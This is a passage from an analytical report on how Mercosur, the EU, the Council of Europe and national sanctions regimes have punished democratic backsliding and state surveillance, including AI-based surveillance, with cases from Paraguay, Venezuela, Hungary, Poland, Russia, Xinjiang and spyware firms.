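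Governments may also have accepted democracy clauses because they expected them to apply to other countries. Closa and Palestini Céspedes (2018), in *Tutelage and regime survival in regional organizations' democracy protection*, asked why South American states let their neighbours punish them. Officials assumed that the larger, more stable countries would enforce the clauses against the small, fragile ones.

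### Paraguay and Venezuela in Mercosur

Mercosur, the South American trade bloc founded by Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, has a shorter rule. Its Ushuaia Protocol of 1998 applies to any "rupture of the democratic order", which it does not define. The members first consult each other and the country concerned. If that fails, they may suspend the country's right to take part in Mercosur's bodies, or its other rights and obligations as well. All the other members must agree, so in a bloc of four, three governments can suspend the fourth.

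In June 2012 Paraguay's Congress impeached and removed President Fernando Lugo in about two days, giving his lawyers roughly two hours to present his defence. The constitution allowed impeachment for poor performance of duties, but neighbouring governments considered the hurried trial undemocratic. Mercosur and the Union of South American Nations (UNASUR) suspended Paraguay a week later, but the OAS did not.

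The presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay used the same summit to admit Venezuela to Mercosur. All three had wanted Venezuela to join for years, and only Paraguay's Senate was blocking it. Uruguay's president, José Mujica, later acknowledged that political considerations had outweighed the legal ones. Paraguay complained that the others had not consulted it properly, but Mercosur's tribunal dismissed its case on procedural grounds, so no court ruled on whether the suspension was lawful. The members lifted the suspension in 2013, after a new election.

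Lugo's trial was unfair enough to justify concern, and his neighbours may well have acted partly on principle. But they had a strong interest in the outcome because of Venezuela's admission, and they judged the case themselves. Mercosur also did not apply the same rule to Brazil, its largest member. When Brazil's Congress impeached President Dilma Rousseff in 2016, her supporters also called the process a coup, but Mercosur took no action. The cases did differ, since Rousseff had months to defend herself, but Brazil's size probably helped it avoid action too.

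Mercosur also acted against Venezuela, four years after admitting it. Mauricio Macri had taken office in Argentina in December 2015 and Michel Temer had replaced Rousseff in Brazil, and both came from parties that opposed Maduro. In September 2016 the other members gave Venezuela until December to adopt about 400 Mercosur rules and 50 agreements into its law. The country was in economic collapse and could not comply, so they suspended it on 1 December. The official reason was the missed deadline, though Maduro's conduct was part of the justification.

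Mercosur did not invoke the Ushuaia Protocol until Venezuela's Supreme Court took over the National Assembly's functions in March 2017. Uruguay's left-wing government had resisted punishing Maduro, but its foreign minister conceded that "a rupture of the democratic order means a rupture of the democratic order". On 5 August, after Venezuela elected a Constituent Assembly in July, Mercosur's members suspended the country for breaking democratic rule. Palestini believes they probably would not have done so unless Argentina, Brazil and the United States had all wanted it. The evidence was much stronger than in Paraguay's case, but the penalty took far longer, and Maduro stayed in power for another eight years.

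UNASUR chose to keep mediating in Venezuela rather than impose sanctions as Maduro's government became more authoritarian. Maduro preferred it to the OAS, and critics accused it of protecting him. In April 2018 half of its 12 members suspended their participation, and the organisation soon stopped functioning. Ideological rivalry contributed to the split, but the case suggests that an organisation can also lose members by failing to enforce its rules.

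### When the incumbent uses AI

Suppose an elected government uses AI to search its opponents' messages and tax records for any offence, then prosecutes the people it catches. It also sends every voter personalised propaganda at public expense. The defendants may be guilty, the courts stay open and elections take place on time. The Democratic Charter's reference to an "unconstitutional alteration" is broad enough to cover this, but other governments would have to show that thousands of separate decisions, many of them lawful, added up to a serious alteration. An OAS mission under Article 18 would need the government's permission to visit and look for proof.

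Venezuela's breaches became easy to recognise partly because Maduro had lost a parliamentary election and needed to get around the result. A president who used AI to keep the opposition from winning would not need to strip parliament of its powers, so the kind of event that finally led Mercosur to act might never happen. An organisation that waits for such an event could therefore never have to decide whether to respond, even as a country loses its democracy.

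It could instead review every member on fixed dates and judge together any changes in who controls the courts, how many opposition candidates are in prison, and which agencies can search citizens' data without a warrant. Such a review would be open to the abuse that Paraguay complained of, so it would be a better basis for an inquiry than for suspension. It would also be subject to executive bias, since presidents who use similar software at home would have good reason not to call its use a violation.

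## Europe: suspending votes and withholding money

The European Union can suspend a member state's right to vote or withhold EU money from it. It has tried both against Poland and Hungary, but while it has withheld money on a very large scale, it has never suspended a member's vote. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, wrote a new constitution and gradually put its allies in charge of the courts, the prosecution service and much of the media. Poland's Law and Justice party, in office from 2015 to 2023, took control of the Constitutional Tribunal and created a chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. Both parties had won elections and acted mainly through parliament, and the Organization of American States has found this kind of case the hardest to deal with.

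### The stages of Article 7

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union protects the Union's basic values, which include democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It has three stages:

1. **Warning.** The European Commission (the EU's executive), the European Parliament or a third of the member states makes a proposal. The Council, where each government has a minister, hears the accused government and may then declare a "clear risk of a serious breach". This takes four-fifths of the other members, currently 21 out of 26, and the consent of two-thirds of the Parliament's voting members.
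2. **Finding.** The heads of state or government may find a "serious and persistent breach". The accused has no vote, but all the others must agree, although abstentions do not count as opposition. The Parliament must consent again.
3. **Penalty.** The Council may suspend some of the member's rights, including its vote. It needs a qualified majority, which here means 72 per cent of the other governments, representing 65 per cent of those countries' population. The member keeps all its obligations.

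The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Orbán promised to veto any finding against Poland, and the Polish government promised to veto any finding against Hungary. Some lawyers suggested judging both countries at once so that neither could vote on the other. But the treaty bars only "the Member State in question" from voting, and nobody tested whether that could mean two states.

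Ministers held hearings for years but never voted on the warning. The vetoes do not explain this, because six governments would have had to oppose the warning to block it. Many ministers probably saw no point in starting a process that would fail at the next stage, and they needed Polish and Hungarian votes on other matters. Some may also have disliked the precedent. By the time Poland's opposition took office in December 2023, Orbán had a new potential protector in Robert Fico, who had returned as Slovakia's prime minister that October.

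The EU's Court of Justice can find a breach without the governments' agreement. In April 2026 it ruled for the first time that a national law violated the Union's basic values themselves. The case concerned a 2021 Hungarian law restricting what minors could see about homosexuality and transgender people (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*). The Court limited this kind of ruling to "manifest and particularly serious breaches". It can fine a government that ignores a judgment but cannot take away that government's vote.

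### Three ways to withhold money

The EU has had more success with attaching conditions to its funding. The Jacques Delors Centre's *Raising the cost of rule of law breaches* (2026) compares three instruments for doing this, which differ mainly in who must agree before the EU can withhold money.

The first is a regulation of December 2020 that covers the whole EU budget. It applies only if a breach of the rule of law affects the budget, or seriously risks doing so, "in a sufficiently direct way". Corrupt public procurement is one example. The Commission proposes a measure and the Council decides by the usual qualified majority, 55 per cent of governments representing 65 per cent of the population. Poland and Hungary held up the EU's seven-year budget over this regulation. They gave way after the other leaders promised that the Commission would not use it until the Court had ruled on whether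 it was legal. The Court upheld it in February 2022.

The second covers cohesion funds, which mainly support poorer regions. A government must respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it spends them. If it does not, the Commission can decide on its own not to reimburse the government's expenses.

The third applied to the recovery fund that the EU set up during the pandemic. Each government agreed a plan with the Commission and the Council, and received money only as it met the plan's milestones. Poland and Hungary also had "super milestones", which they had to meet before receiving any regular payment. Amnesty International Hungary (2025) counts 27 of these for Hungary, four of them on judicial independence. The recovery fund paid nothing until the government had acted, whereas under the 2020 regulation money flows until the Council stops it, so a divided Council helps the accused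 government.

Because the 2020 regulation requires a link to the EU budget, it would exclude much government misuse of AI. In March 2025, for example, Orbán's government banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify participants. These measures threaten privacy and freedom of assembly, but they do not put EU money at risk. The Charter condition fits better, although the Commission would still have to connect the violation to how the country used its EU funds.

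### One freeze from finding to release

The EU has used the 2020 regulation only once, against Hungary:

- **Finding:** In April 2022 the Commission formally notified Hungary of its concerns about procurement, conflicts of interest and weak prosecution of corruption. Hungary offered 17 remedies.
- **Proposal:** In September the Commission proposed suspending 65 per cent of three cohesion programmes, about €7.5 billion.
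- **Freeze:** In December the Council reduced this to 55 per cent, or €6.3 billion. It also barred new EU grants to "public interest trusts", the foundations through which Orbán's allies ran many universities.
- **Failed remedy:** In December 2024 Hungary notified the Commission of a new law on the trusts. The Commission found that it did not remove the risk of conflicts of interest on their boards, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles*.
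- **New remedies:** A new Hungarian government sent its own measures on 9 September 2026. Two weeks later the Commission proposed lifting the freeze.
- **Release:** The Council agreed by qualified majority on 13 October.

By then only €4.2 billion was left to recover. Infostart's *Újabb milliárdok érkeznek Magyarországra az unióból, a diákok is örülhetnek* (2026) says that Hungary had lost some of the money and that some had been moved elsewhere. EU commitments expire if a country does not use them within a few years, so a freeze can become a permanent loss. The release restored the EU's commitment to fund projects, but Hungary still has to carry them out and submit claims before the EU pays.

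### Poland's €137 billion

Poland had the most money at stake. According to the Delors Centre, the Commission withheld €76.5 billion in cohesion funds from Poland, and another €59.8 billion from the recovery fund was blocked. The total, €136.3 billion, is close to the "up to €137 billion" that the Commission announced in February 2024. Poland could now claim that money over several years, and €34.5 billion of it was loans.

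The Commission released the money about ten weeks after Donald Tusk's government replaced Law and Justice. Tusk's ministers had presented an action plan for the courts, but many of the necessary laws did not yet exist, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could block them. The Commission nevertheless ended the Article 7 case in May 2024. Wahl cites the law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, who argue that the Commission moved too quickly and should pay only once laws are in force and officials apply them.

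The Commission had some reason to trust Tusk's government, which had stopped defying EU judgments and wanted to repair the courts. Withholding the money would have punished the government for the actions of a president it did not control. But the Commission gave up most of its leverage before the reforms were complete, and President Duda then blocked important parts of them.

### Hungary after the election

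On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to change the constitution. Magyar took office on 9 May. On 29 May he and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. Hungary would fight corruption, protect academic freedom, meet the outstanding milestones and revise its recovery plan.

The recovery fund was about to end, so the government worked quickly to meet all milestones by the 31 August deadline. That day a minister said parliament had adopted more than 100 pieces of legislation to unlock the money, as Xinhua's *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds* (2026) reports. Hungary also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join it.

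On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones and targets for its only payment from the fund. The exception was a report on tax rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*. According to Infostart's *Többezer milliárd forintot fizet ki Magyarországnak még idén Brüsszel* (2026), the money should arrive by 31 December, once a committee of national officials gives its opinion and the Commission makes a formal decision.

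The near-perfect score calls for some caution because Hungary was no longer following its original plan. In June it told the EU that the old plan was unachievable, mainly because of costs and delays, and the Council of the EU approved a new one in July. Two weeks later, according to the Council, Hungary asked to change 36 measures in the new plan. Such revisions were common near the fund's deadline, and the reforms of the courts and anti-corruption bodies remained in the plan.

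News reports give very different totals for Hungary's frozen money because they count different things:

| Amount | What it refers to | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About €32 billion | All funds withheld in late 2022: €21.9 billion in cohesion money and €10.4 billion from the recovery fund | Partly released, partly lost |
| €10.2 billion | Cohesion money released in December 2023 | Released, but challenged in court |
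| €6.3 billion | The part of the cohesion money frozen under the 2020 regulation | €4.2 billion restored |
| €10 billion | The revised recovery plan: €6.5 billion in grants and €3.5 billion in loans | Nearly all approved, not yet paid |
| €6.4 billion | Cohesion money in the May agreement | €4.2 billion restored; about €2 billion still blocked in September |
| €16.4 billion | The whole May agreement | The two previous rows added together |

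The remaining €2 billion depends on changes to asylum rules, the child protection law and academic freedom, which Hungary promised to make by the end of the year, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. Two other totals are harder to check. Racz (2026), in *€16.4bn of EU funds to Hungary now conditionally unblocked*, says that €17.6 billion was blocked just before the May agreement, but some newspapers put the money frozen under Orbán at about €20 billion. The €20 billion is roughly the €32 billion minus the 2023 release and the €2.1 billion that Hungary can no longer recover from the 2022 freeze. The figures of €4.2 billion and €10 billion are the safest to use because the Commission's own decisions support them.

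The Article 7 case is still open after ministers reviewed it in May, June and October. According to European Pravda's *В Еврокомиссии напомнили, что не могут сами прекратить процедуру против Венгрии* (2026), the Commission cannot end the case because the Parliament started it, so either the Parliament must withdraw its proposal or the Council must conclude its discussions. The Parliament is due to vote in December and needs a two-thirds majority, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*. The centre-right European People's Party wants to end the case, and parties further right probably will too, since they opposed it from the start. In a debate on 24 November, socialists, liberals and greens said it was too early to end it.

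### Did the money make a difference?

There is some evidence that withholding money changed what the governments did. In 2022 Poland abolished its disciplinary chamber for judges, although it created another chamber in its place, and in 2023 Hungary gave a council of judges more power over the administration of the courts. But both governments did little beyond what they hoped would release the next payment. In July 2025 the Commission found that Hungary had made progress on only one of the previous year's key recommendations (cited in European Parliament, 2025). Orbán chose to lose billions rather than give up control of the institutions that helped keep him in power.

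Withholding the money may instead have helped voters change the government. Magyar campaigned on bringing the EU funds home, and the Delors Centre considers this promise a key part of his success. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian socialist in the European Parliament, goes further, arguing that European money built Orbán's "mafia state" and that it collapsed once the funding stopped in 2022. Orbán won easily in April 2022, before the freeze, and lost the next election, which is compatible with her claim. But he lost more than three years after the freeze, and a lot else had happened by then.

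Domestic causes alone could explain much of the result. Inflation in Hungary passed 25 per cent in early 2023, and the economy then barely grew. In February 2024 the president resigned after pardoning a man who had helped cover up child abuse. The scandal brought Magyar, then a little-known Fidesz insider, into politics. In Poland, Law and Justice had angered many voters with a near-total ban on abortion. It still won more votes than any other party in 2023, but it lost power because it could not form a majority.

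These explanations overlap, because the lack of EU money also hurt the economy and gave the opposition a simple way to show what corruption cost. Nobody can measure the effects separately, because there are only two countries to study and no comparable ones that were left alone. Most likely, domestic discontent decided both elections and the frozen money strengthened the opposition's case. Conditionality then had its clearest effect under governments that already wanted to comply, because it gave them deadlines and a reward. It would do much less against a ruler who controlled elections so completely that voters could not remove him.

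### Trades, bystanders and double standards

Critics say that the Commission released money in exchange for votes on other matters. On 13 December 2023 it released €10.2 billion for Hungary. The next day Orbán, who had threatened to veto membership talks with Ukraine, left the room while the other leaders agreed to open them. A year earlier, the Council had reduced the amount frozen to €6.3 billion as part of a package in which Hungary also dropped its vetoes on a loan to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax.

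The Commission replied that the 2023 release followed from Hungary's judicial reform, which had been in preparation for months. The European Parliament disagreed and sued. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the Court, concluded that the release was illegal, but the Court had not ruled when the Delors Centre wrote in April 2026. The timing alone does not prove a trade, but it shows the weakness of a system in which the offender still votes on everything else and can offer those votes in exchange for leniency.

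The freezes also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Cohesion money pays for railways, schools and hospitals in poor regions. The ban on grants to the trusts cut many Hungarian students and researchers off from Erasmus+, the EU's exchange programme, and Horizon Europe, which funds research. To limit the damage, the regulation requires governments to keep paying the people and organisations that were promised EU money. This helps a farmer or a town that already has a contract, but not a student whose university can no longer apply. Supporters of the ban make a fair argument that Orbán was responsible for the harm to students, because he could have ended the ban at any time by taking politicians and their associates off the trusts' boards.

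A newer objection is that the EU judges friendly governments more gently. In July 2026 Hungary's parliament amended the constitution to remove the president immediately and restore an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which ended four judges' terms. Patryk Jaki, a Polish conservative in the European Parliament, complained that Poland had lost funds over similar steps, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Orbán Viktor politikáját is példaként említette, amikor nekiment Brüsszelnek az osztrák képviselő* (2026). The comparison has some force, because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against both Orbán's government and Poland's Law and Justice government for forcing judges into early retirement. Magyar's supporters reply that he is undoing a captured system, and the same amendment restored the Constitutional Court's full powers. But governments that replace judges usually claim to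 be repairing something, so the Commission would be more convincing if it published a test for such removals and applied it to Magyar as well.

### The proposals for 2028 to 2034

When the recovery fund closes at the end of 2026, the EU will lose its strongest instrument. For the next seven-year budget, the Commission has proposed a large new fund that would combine money for regions, farming, migration and other purposes. Governments would receive it through national plans modelled on the recovery fund, so the Commission could again demand reforms before paying. The Charter condition would extend to farm subsidies, which it does not cover now. A separate rule-of-law condition would no longer require a direct link between the breach and the budget.

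The Council would still have to approve penalties under the rule-of-law condition by qualified majority. If a government had broken both conditions, the Commission would have to use this procedure first, even though it can enforce the Charter condition on its own. The Delors Centre wants to drop the rule that this procedure comes first and let penalties take effect unless a qualified majority rejects them.

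This would matter most if the offender were large. Four governments can block a qualified majority if they represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and Hungary has only about 2 per cent. France, Italy, Poland and any fourth country would be enough. A rich member also depends less on EU money, since it pays more into the budget than it receives. Every government must also agree to the seven-year budget, so any of them can demand weaker conditions in return for its consent, as Poland and Hungary did in 2020.

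### Russia and the Council of Europe

The EU has no power to expel a member, but the Council of Europe does. Its Committee of Ministers, in which each member state has one vote, can suspend a state that seriously violates the organisation's principles and end its membership if it does not leave. Two-thirds of the votes cast are enough, and no government has a veto.

It used this power against Russia only after a long period of leniency. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia stayed a member and kept its seat in the Committee of Ministers. It boycotted the Assembly and in 2017 stopped paying its contribution, about 7 per cent of the organisation's budget. In June 2019 the Assembly voted by 118 to 62 to let the delegation return with full rights, although Russia still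 held Crimea.

Ukraine's delegates called this a surrender to blackmail. Supporters argued that Russia might otherwise leave, and that its citizens would then lose access to the European Court of Human Rights. Their concern was reasonable, but Russia had shown that a large contributor could make punishing it expensive, and the Assembly had restored Russia's rights without getting anything for Ukraine in return.

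Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers suspended Russia the next day. On 15 March Russia announced that it was leaving, and on 16 March the Committee ended its membership immediately. Russia's power did not protect it this time because the invasion was impossible to deny, few members were willing to defend it, and a two-thirds majority could decide without Russia's consent. But expulsion did not stop the war, and it left the organisation with even less influence in Moscow.

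Russia's roughly 140 million people lost the protection that the Assembly had wanted to preserve. The Strasbourg court can still judge violations that Russia committed before 16 September 2022, when it ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. More than 17,000 cases against Russia were pending on that date. But Russia has passed a law against carrying out any judgment that took effect after 15 March 2022, so people who win may receive nothing. People persecuted since September 2022 cannot go to the court. They can complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, but its decisions are not binding.

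Russia had often ignored the court's more important rulings, so expulsion harmed its citizens less than losing an effective court would have. Even so, the government had usually paid compensation, and the judgments gave victims an official record of what it had done to them. If a coalition expelled a government for persecuting people with AI, the victims might likewise lose the only outside court that could hear their cases. The coalition could reduce this harm by taking away the government's vote and seat while keeping the country bound by the human rights treaty, though a government determined to escape the court could still withdraw.

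## Sanctions on officials, agencies and suppliers

When the Council of Europe expelled Russia, millions of people who had done nothing wrong lost access to the European Court of Human Rights. To avoid such harm, governments use targeted sanctions, which penalise only the officials, agencies and firms behind an abuse. Governments can also use these sanctions against a country that belongs to no organisation with a democracy clause.

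### How a listing works

The EU has had a worldwide human rights sanctions regime since December 2020. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1999* (2020) applies it to genocide, crimes against humanity and other serious violations, including torture and arbitrary detention. The regime can therefore cover a minister whose police arbitrarily detain opponents, whether an officer or an AI system selected them.

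Before the EU imposes human rights sanctions on a person or organisation, diplomats assemble a file. They rely mostly on public sources, such as press investigations, because they may have to defend the file in court. All 27 governments must then agree to the listing, and the EU publishes the name with a short statement of reasons. Banks in the EU must freeze any funds held by those listed, and nobody in the EU may give them more. Listed people also cannot enter the EU. The sanctions covered 152 people and 49 entities in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends its global human rights sanctions until 2031*.

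Banks do most of the enforcement. They check customers against sanctions lists, and many refuse anyone connected to a listed person, because a fine could cost far more than the account earns. After the United States sanctioned Carrie Lam, Hong Kong's chief executive, in August 2020, she said she kept piles of cash at home because she had no bank account. China opposed the sanctions, but banks in Hong Kong still needed access to dollars. Lam stayed in office for almost two more years and did not change course.

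Listed people often evade a freeze by moving property to a relative or by selling enough of a company that their stake falls below the level at which the freeze covers it, which in the United States is 50 per cent. A listed firm can change its name or buy through a trader in another country. Sanctions officials may list the relative or the trader too, but often only months or years later.

The United States has two main lists. People on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals lose access to their American assets, and Americans may not do business with them. The Commerce Department's Entity List does not freeze assets, but suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to anyone on it. The department usually refuses the licence, and a listing also frightens investors. Omri Lavie, a founder of the Israeli spyware company NSO, left out both effects when he said, according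 to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that his company's listing simply forced American suppliers to ask for permission.

### Xinjiang and China's countersanctions

In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over Xinjiang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names the regional police authority, 18 local police bureaus, a police college and eight companies. The companies included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The bureau cited the organisations' role in "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this appears to be the first time the Commerce Department used the list against companies over human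 rights abuses that did not otherwise involve American-controlled goods.

The committee that decides on listings needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation acts against American security or foreign policy interests. It gave the same reason for listing all 28 organisations and did not describe what each company had sold to the police. A company that wanted to change its conduct to get off the list would have had to guess which contracts to end.

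The Treasury followed in July 2020 with sanctions on the regional police authority in Xinjiang and on officials including Chen Quanguo, the region's Communist Party secretary. On 22 March 2021 the EU listed four Xinjiang officials and one police bureau, but left out Chen, the most senior official responsible. The United States, Britain and Canada announced similar measures the same day.

China retaliated within hours with countersanctions. It barred ten Europeans and their families from entering China and restricted their business there. Five were members of the European Parliament, and the others were national legislators and researchers. China also sanctioned the Parliament's human rights subcommittee, an EU committee of ambassadors, a German research institute and a Danish foundation. It punished more people than the EU had, and most of them had criticised China's policies but had no power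 to impose sanctions.

The countersanctions also hurt China. In May 2021 the Parliament voted 599 to 30 not to consider an investment agreement with China while they remained in force. China lifted the measures against sitting members of the Parliament in April 2025, but the agreement had still not been ratified. The EU has not had to make any comparable concession. On 1 December 2026 it extended all current listings under its human rights regime for another year, according to the Council of the EU's *Human Rights* (2026). Those listings would include the Xinjiang officials unless the EU had removed them earlier.

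The American listings did not stop Hikvision, the largest supplier, from growing. Its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. SenseTime had to postpone its stock market flotation in December 2021, when the Treasury banned Americans from investing in it, but it raised about $740 million in Hong Kong weeks later. Both companies might have grown faster without the listings. To estimate the effect, a researcher would have to compare them with similar Chinese firms that the United States did not list.

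The effect on policing is also uncertain. China said in December 2019 that everyone in the "vocational" centres had graduated, and journalists later found some of the centres closed. But many detainees had been sent to ordinary prisons to serve long sentences, and these transfers began before most of the sanctions.

### Facial recognition in Moscow

The EU has already sanctioned a government for using AI to find political opponents. On 20 July 2023 it listed Moscow's police directorate, the city's information technology department, the heads of both and a deputy mayor. Agence Europe reports that it also listed three companies that produced facial recognition systems or organised tenders for them. According to the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023), the technology department developed the system with suppliers such as NtechLab and passed its data to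 the police, who used it to monitor and arbitrarily detain journalists and opposition activists. Police also used it to track down men avoiding conscription.

The EU had unusually good proof, because two weeks earlier the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in favour of Nikolay Glukhin, a lone protester whom Moscow police had arrested in the metro after using facial recognition. The court could still rule on his case after Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe because the arrest took place in 2019.

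The EU did not sanction NtechLab's holding company until June 2026, according to Meduza (2026). Until it is sanctioned, a parent company can keep raising money and signing contracts. In July, the EU sanctioned three makers of equipment for Russia's system for intercepting calls, messages and internet traffic, along with four of their managers, according to Eunews (2026). But by 2026 Russia faced so many other sanctions that these probably added little.

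Sanctions affect officials, agencies and suppliers differently. Officials are personally responsible, but many keep their money at home, and a loyal one may treat being sanctioned as an honour. Travel bans cannot apply to an agency, and few agencies have foreign bank accounts, so sanctioning one mainly warns companies not to sell to it. Suppliers usually have the most to lose if they need foreign customers or investors. Russian and Chinese suppliers could fall back on large home markets, which gave them more protection than the spyware companies had.

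### NSO and Intellexa

NSO sells Pegasus, a program that lets a government read everything on a target's phone. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that the Commerce Department added NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware firm, to the Entity List in November 2021, with a presumption that it would refuse export licences. The department found that the firms' tools had helped foreign governments target journalists, activists, academics and embassy staff.

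NSO's finances then declined badly. The listing contributed, but in the same month Apple sued NSO, and Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. WhatsApp had been suing NSO since 2019. The decline is therefore good evidence that several penalties together can hurt a small exporter, but weaker evidence of what the Entity List can do alone.

NSO responded by lobbying the American government, spending more than $1.8 million in roughly the first ten months of 2024 (The Intercept, 2024). In May 2025 American officials said that the Trump administration would not seek to remove the company from the list (Stars and Stripes, 2025). An American company then bought a controlling stake, and NSO appointed David Friedman as chairman. Friedman was once Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and later his ambassador to Israel (Panagiotopoulos, *Will NSO’s US Lobbying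 Pay Off Under Trump?*, 2026). In May 2026 Summer Lee, a Democratic member of Congress, asked the Commerce Department to disclose its contacts with NSO. Her office still described NSO as sanctioned, but added that the company had told a court that American agencies would foreseeably use Pegasus.

The United States used its stronger list against Intellexa, a group of companies that sells a similar program called Predator. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned its founder, Tal Dilian, and Sara Hamou, who specialised in setting up offshore companies. That September it added five more people and a firm in the British Virgin Islands, which it accused of enabling tens of millions of dollars in transactions, according to ICIJ. Naming the managers as well as the companies made it harder for them to start again under another name. The security company Recorded Future saw activity on Predator's servers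 fall after the first sanctions and pick up again by September 2024.

### How names come off the lists

A supplier can earn removal from the US Entity List by changing its business. The Commerce Department listed Sandvine, a Canadian company, in February 2024 because Egypt had used its equipment to monitor and censor the internet. Sandvine promised to leave dozens of authoritarian countries, and the department removed it that October. The threat of staying on the list worked because Sandvine needed American technology more than the Egyptian contract.

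Other removals have had more to do with diplomacy. In 2020 the United States listed a forensic institute run by China's Ministry of Public Security over abuses in Xinjiang. It removed the institute in November 2023 in return for Chinese help against fentanyl. Fentanyl kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, so the trade may have been worthwhile, but the institute came off the list without any improvement in Xinjiang.

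On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou and two other people it had linked to Intellexa from the sanctions list. An American official said they had petitioned for reconsideration and shown they had separated from the group, according to Reuters' *Trump Administration Removes Spyware-linked Execs From Sanctions List* (2025). Dilian stayed on the list. If the three did leave, the sanctions achieved part of their purpose, but the Treasury published no evidence outsiders could check.

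The voting rules also affect how long a listing lasts. The US committee that manages the Entity List adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. EU listings expire unless all member governments renew them, so any one government can threaten to let them lapse. In March 2025 the EU dropped several people from its sanctions over Ukraine after Hungary threatened to block renewal of the whole list.

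A list also becomes less effective if officials stop adding to it. The United States added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). By June, officials had already approved more than 100 Chinese firms for the list, but the administration did not list them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Any front company set up in that period could have bought American goods until officials listed it.

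### How often sanctions work

Researchers disagree about how often sanctions succeed, partly because they define success differently. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (3rd edition, 2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues examined 204 episodes from the First World War to 2000. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctions' goal was achieved, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted an episode as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. About a third of the episodes were successes, rising to about half when the goal was modest, such as the release of a prisoner.

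In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed 40 successes claimed in the 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* and accepted only five. In many of the others, he argued, force had decided the outcome or the target had never given in. His standard may be too strict, because it gives sanctions little credit when they work alongside other pressure. But the book's standard relies heavily on judging what would have happened without sanctions, which nobody can observe.

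The Global Sanctions Data Base avoids some of these judgements by relying mainly on official statements about whether a sender achieved its aims. This makes it easier to cover many cases, and its 2025 release has more than 1,500. But governments like to claim that their policies worked. Even on this measure, the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell.

All these figures miss some of the most effective sanctions, because most datasets leave out cases in which a government gives way to a threat before anyone imposes sanctions. Imposed sanctions fall mainly on targets that have already decided to resist. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi included threats in their data on 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005, and threats alone succeeded more often than imposed sanctions. They could not count private warnings, or governments that never bought a surveillance system because they feared the consequences.

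The figures for targeted sanctions are lower. *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), edited by Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho, found that UN sanctions changed the target's behaviour in about 10 per cent of episodes. They limited what the target could do in a little over a quarter, and sent an effective signal in a similar share. When a government misuses AI, using sanctions to make a surveillance system slower and more expensive may be more realistic than trying to persuade a ruler to give it up.

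Broad sanctions put more pressure on a government but can do terrible harm to its people. In *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (2025), Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot studied 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. They estimated that unilateral sanctions (those imposed without the UN) are associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (range 368,000 to 761,000). They found no such effect for UN sanctions. Sanctioned countries are often at war or badly governed, and statistical controls cannot fully separate the effects of those problems from the effects of sanctions. But even a much smaller death toll would be a strong argument against cutting off a whole economy.

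Governments under sanctions may also falsify evidence of the harm sanctions do. Surveys in the 1990s suggested that sanctions had killed hundreds of thousands of Iraqi children. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the data, and that later surveys showed no comparable rise in child deaths. The episode is a reason to distrust official death tolls, but Iraqis still suffered severe poverty and shortages.

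### Whether trade law allows it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules do not stop a country from refusing visas to officials, but bans on importing a member's AI products or exporting technology to it are harder to justify. The rules forbid most import and export bans on goods and require members to treat each other's goods equally. They restrict bans on services mainly where a member has promised to open its market. Shang and Du argue in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* that two exceptions could justify such bans when a government uses AI to violate rights.

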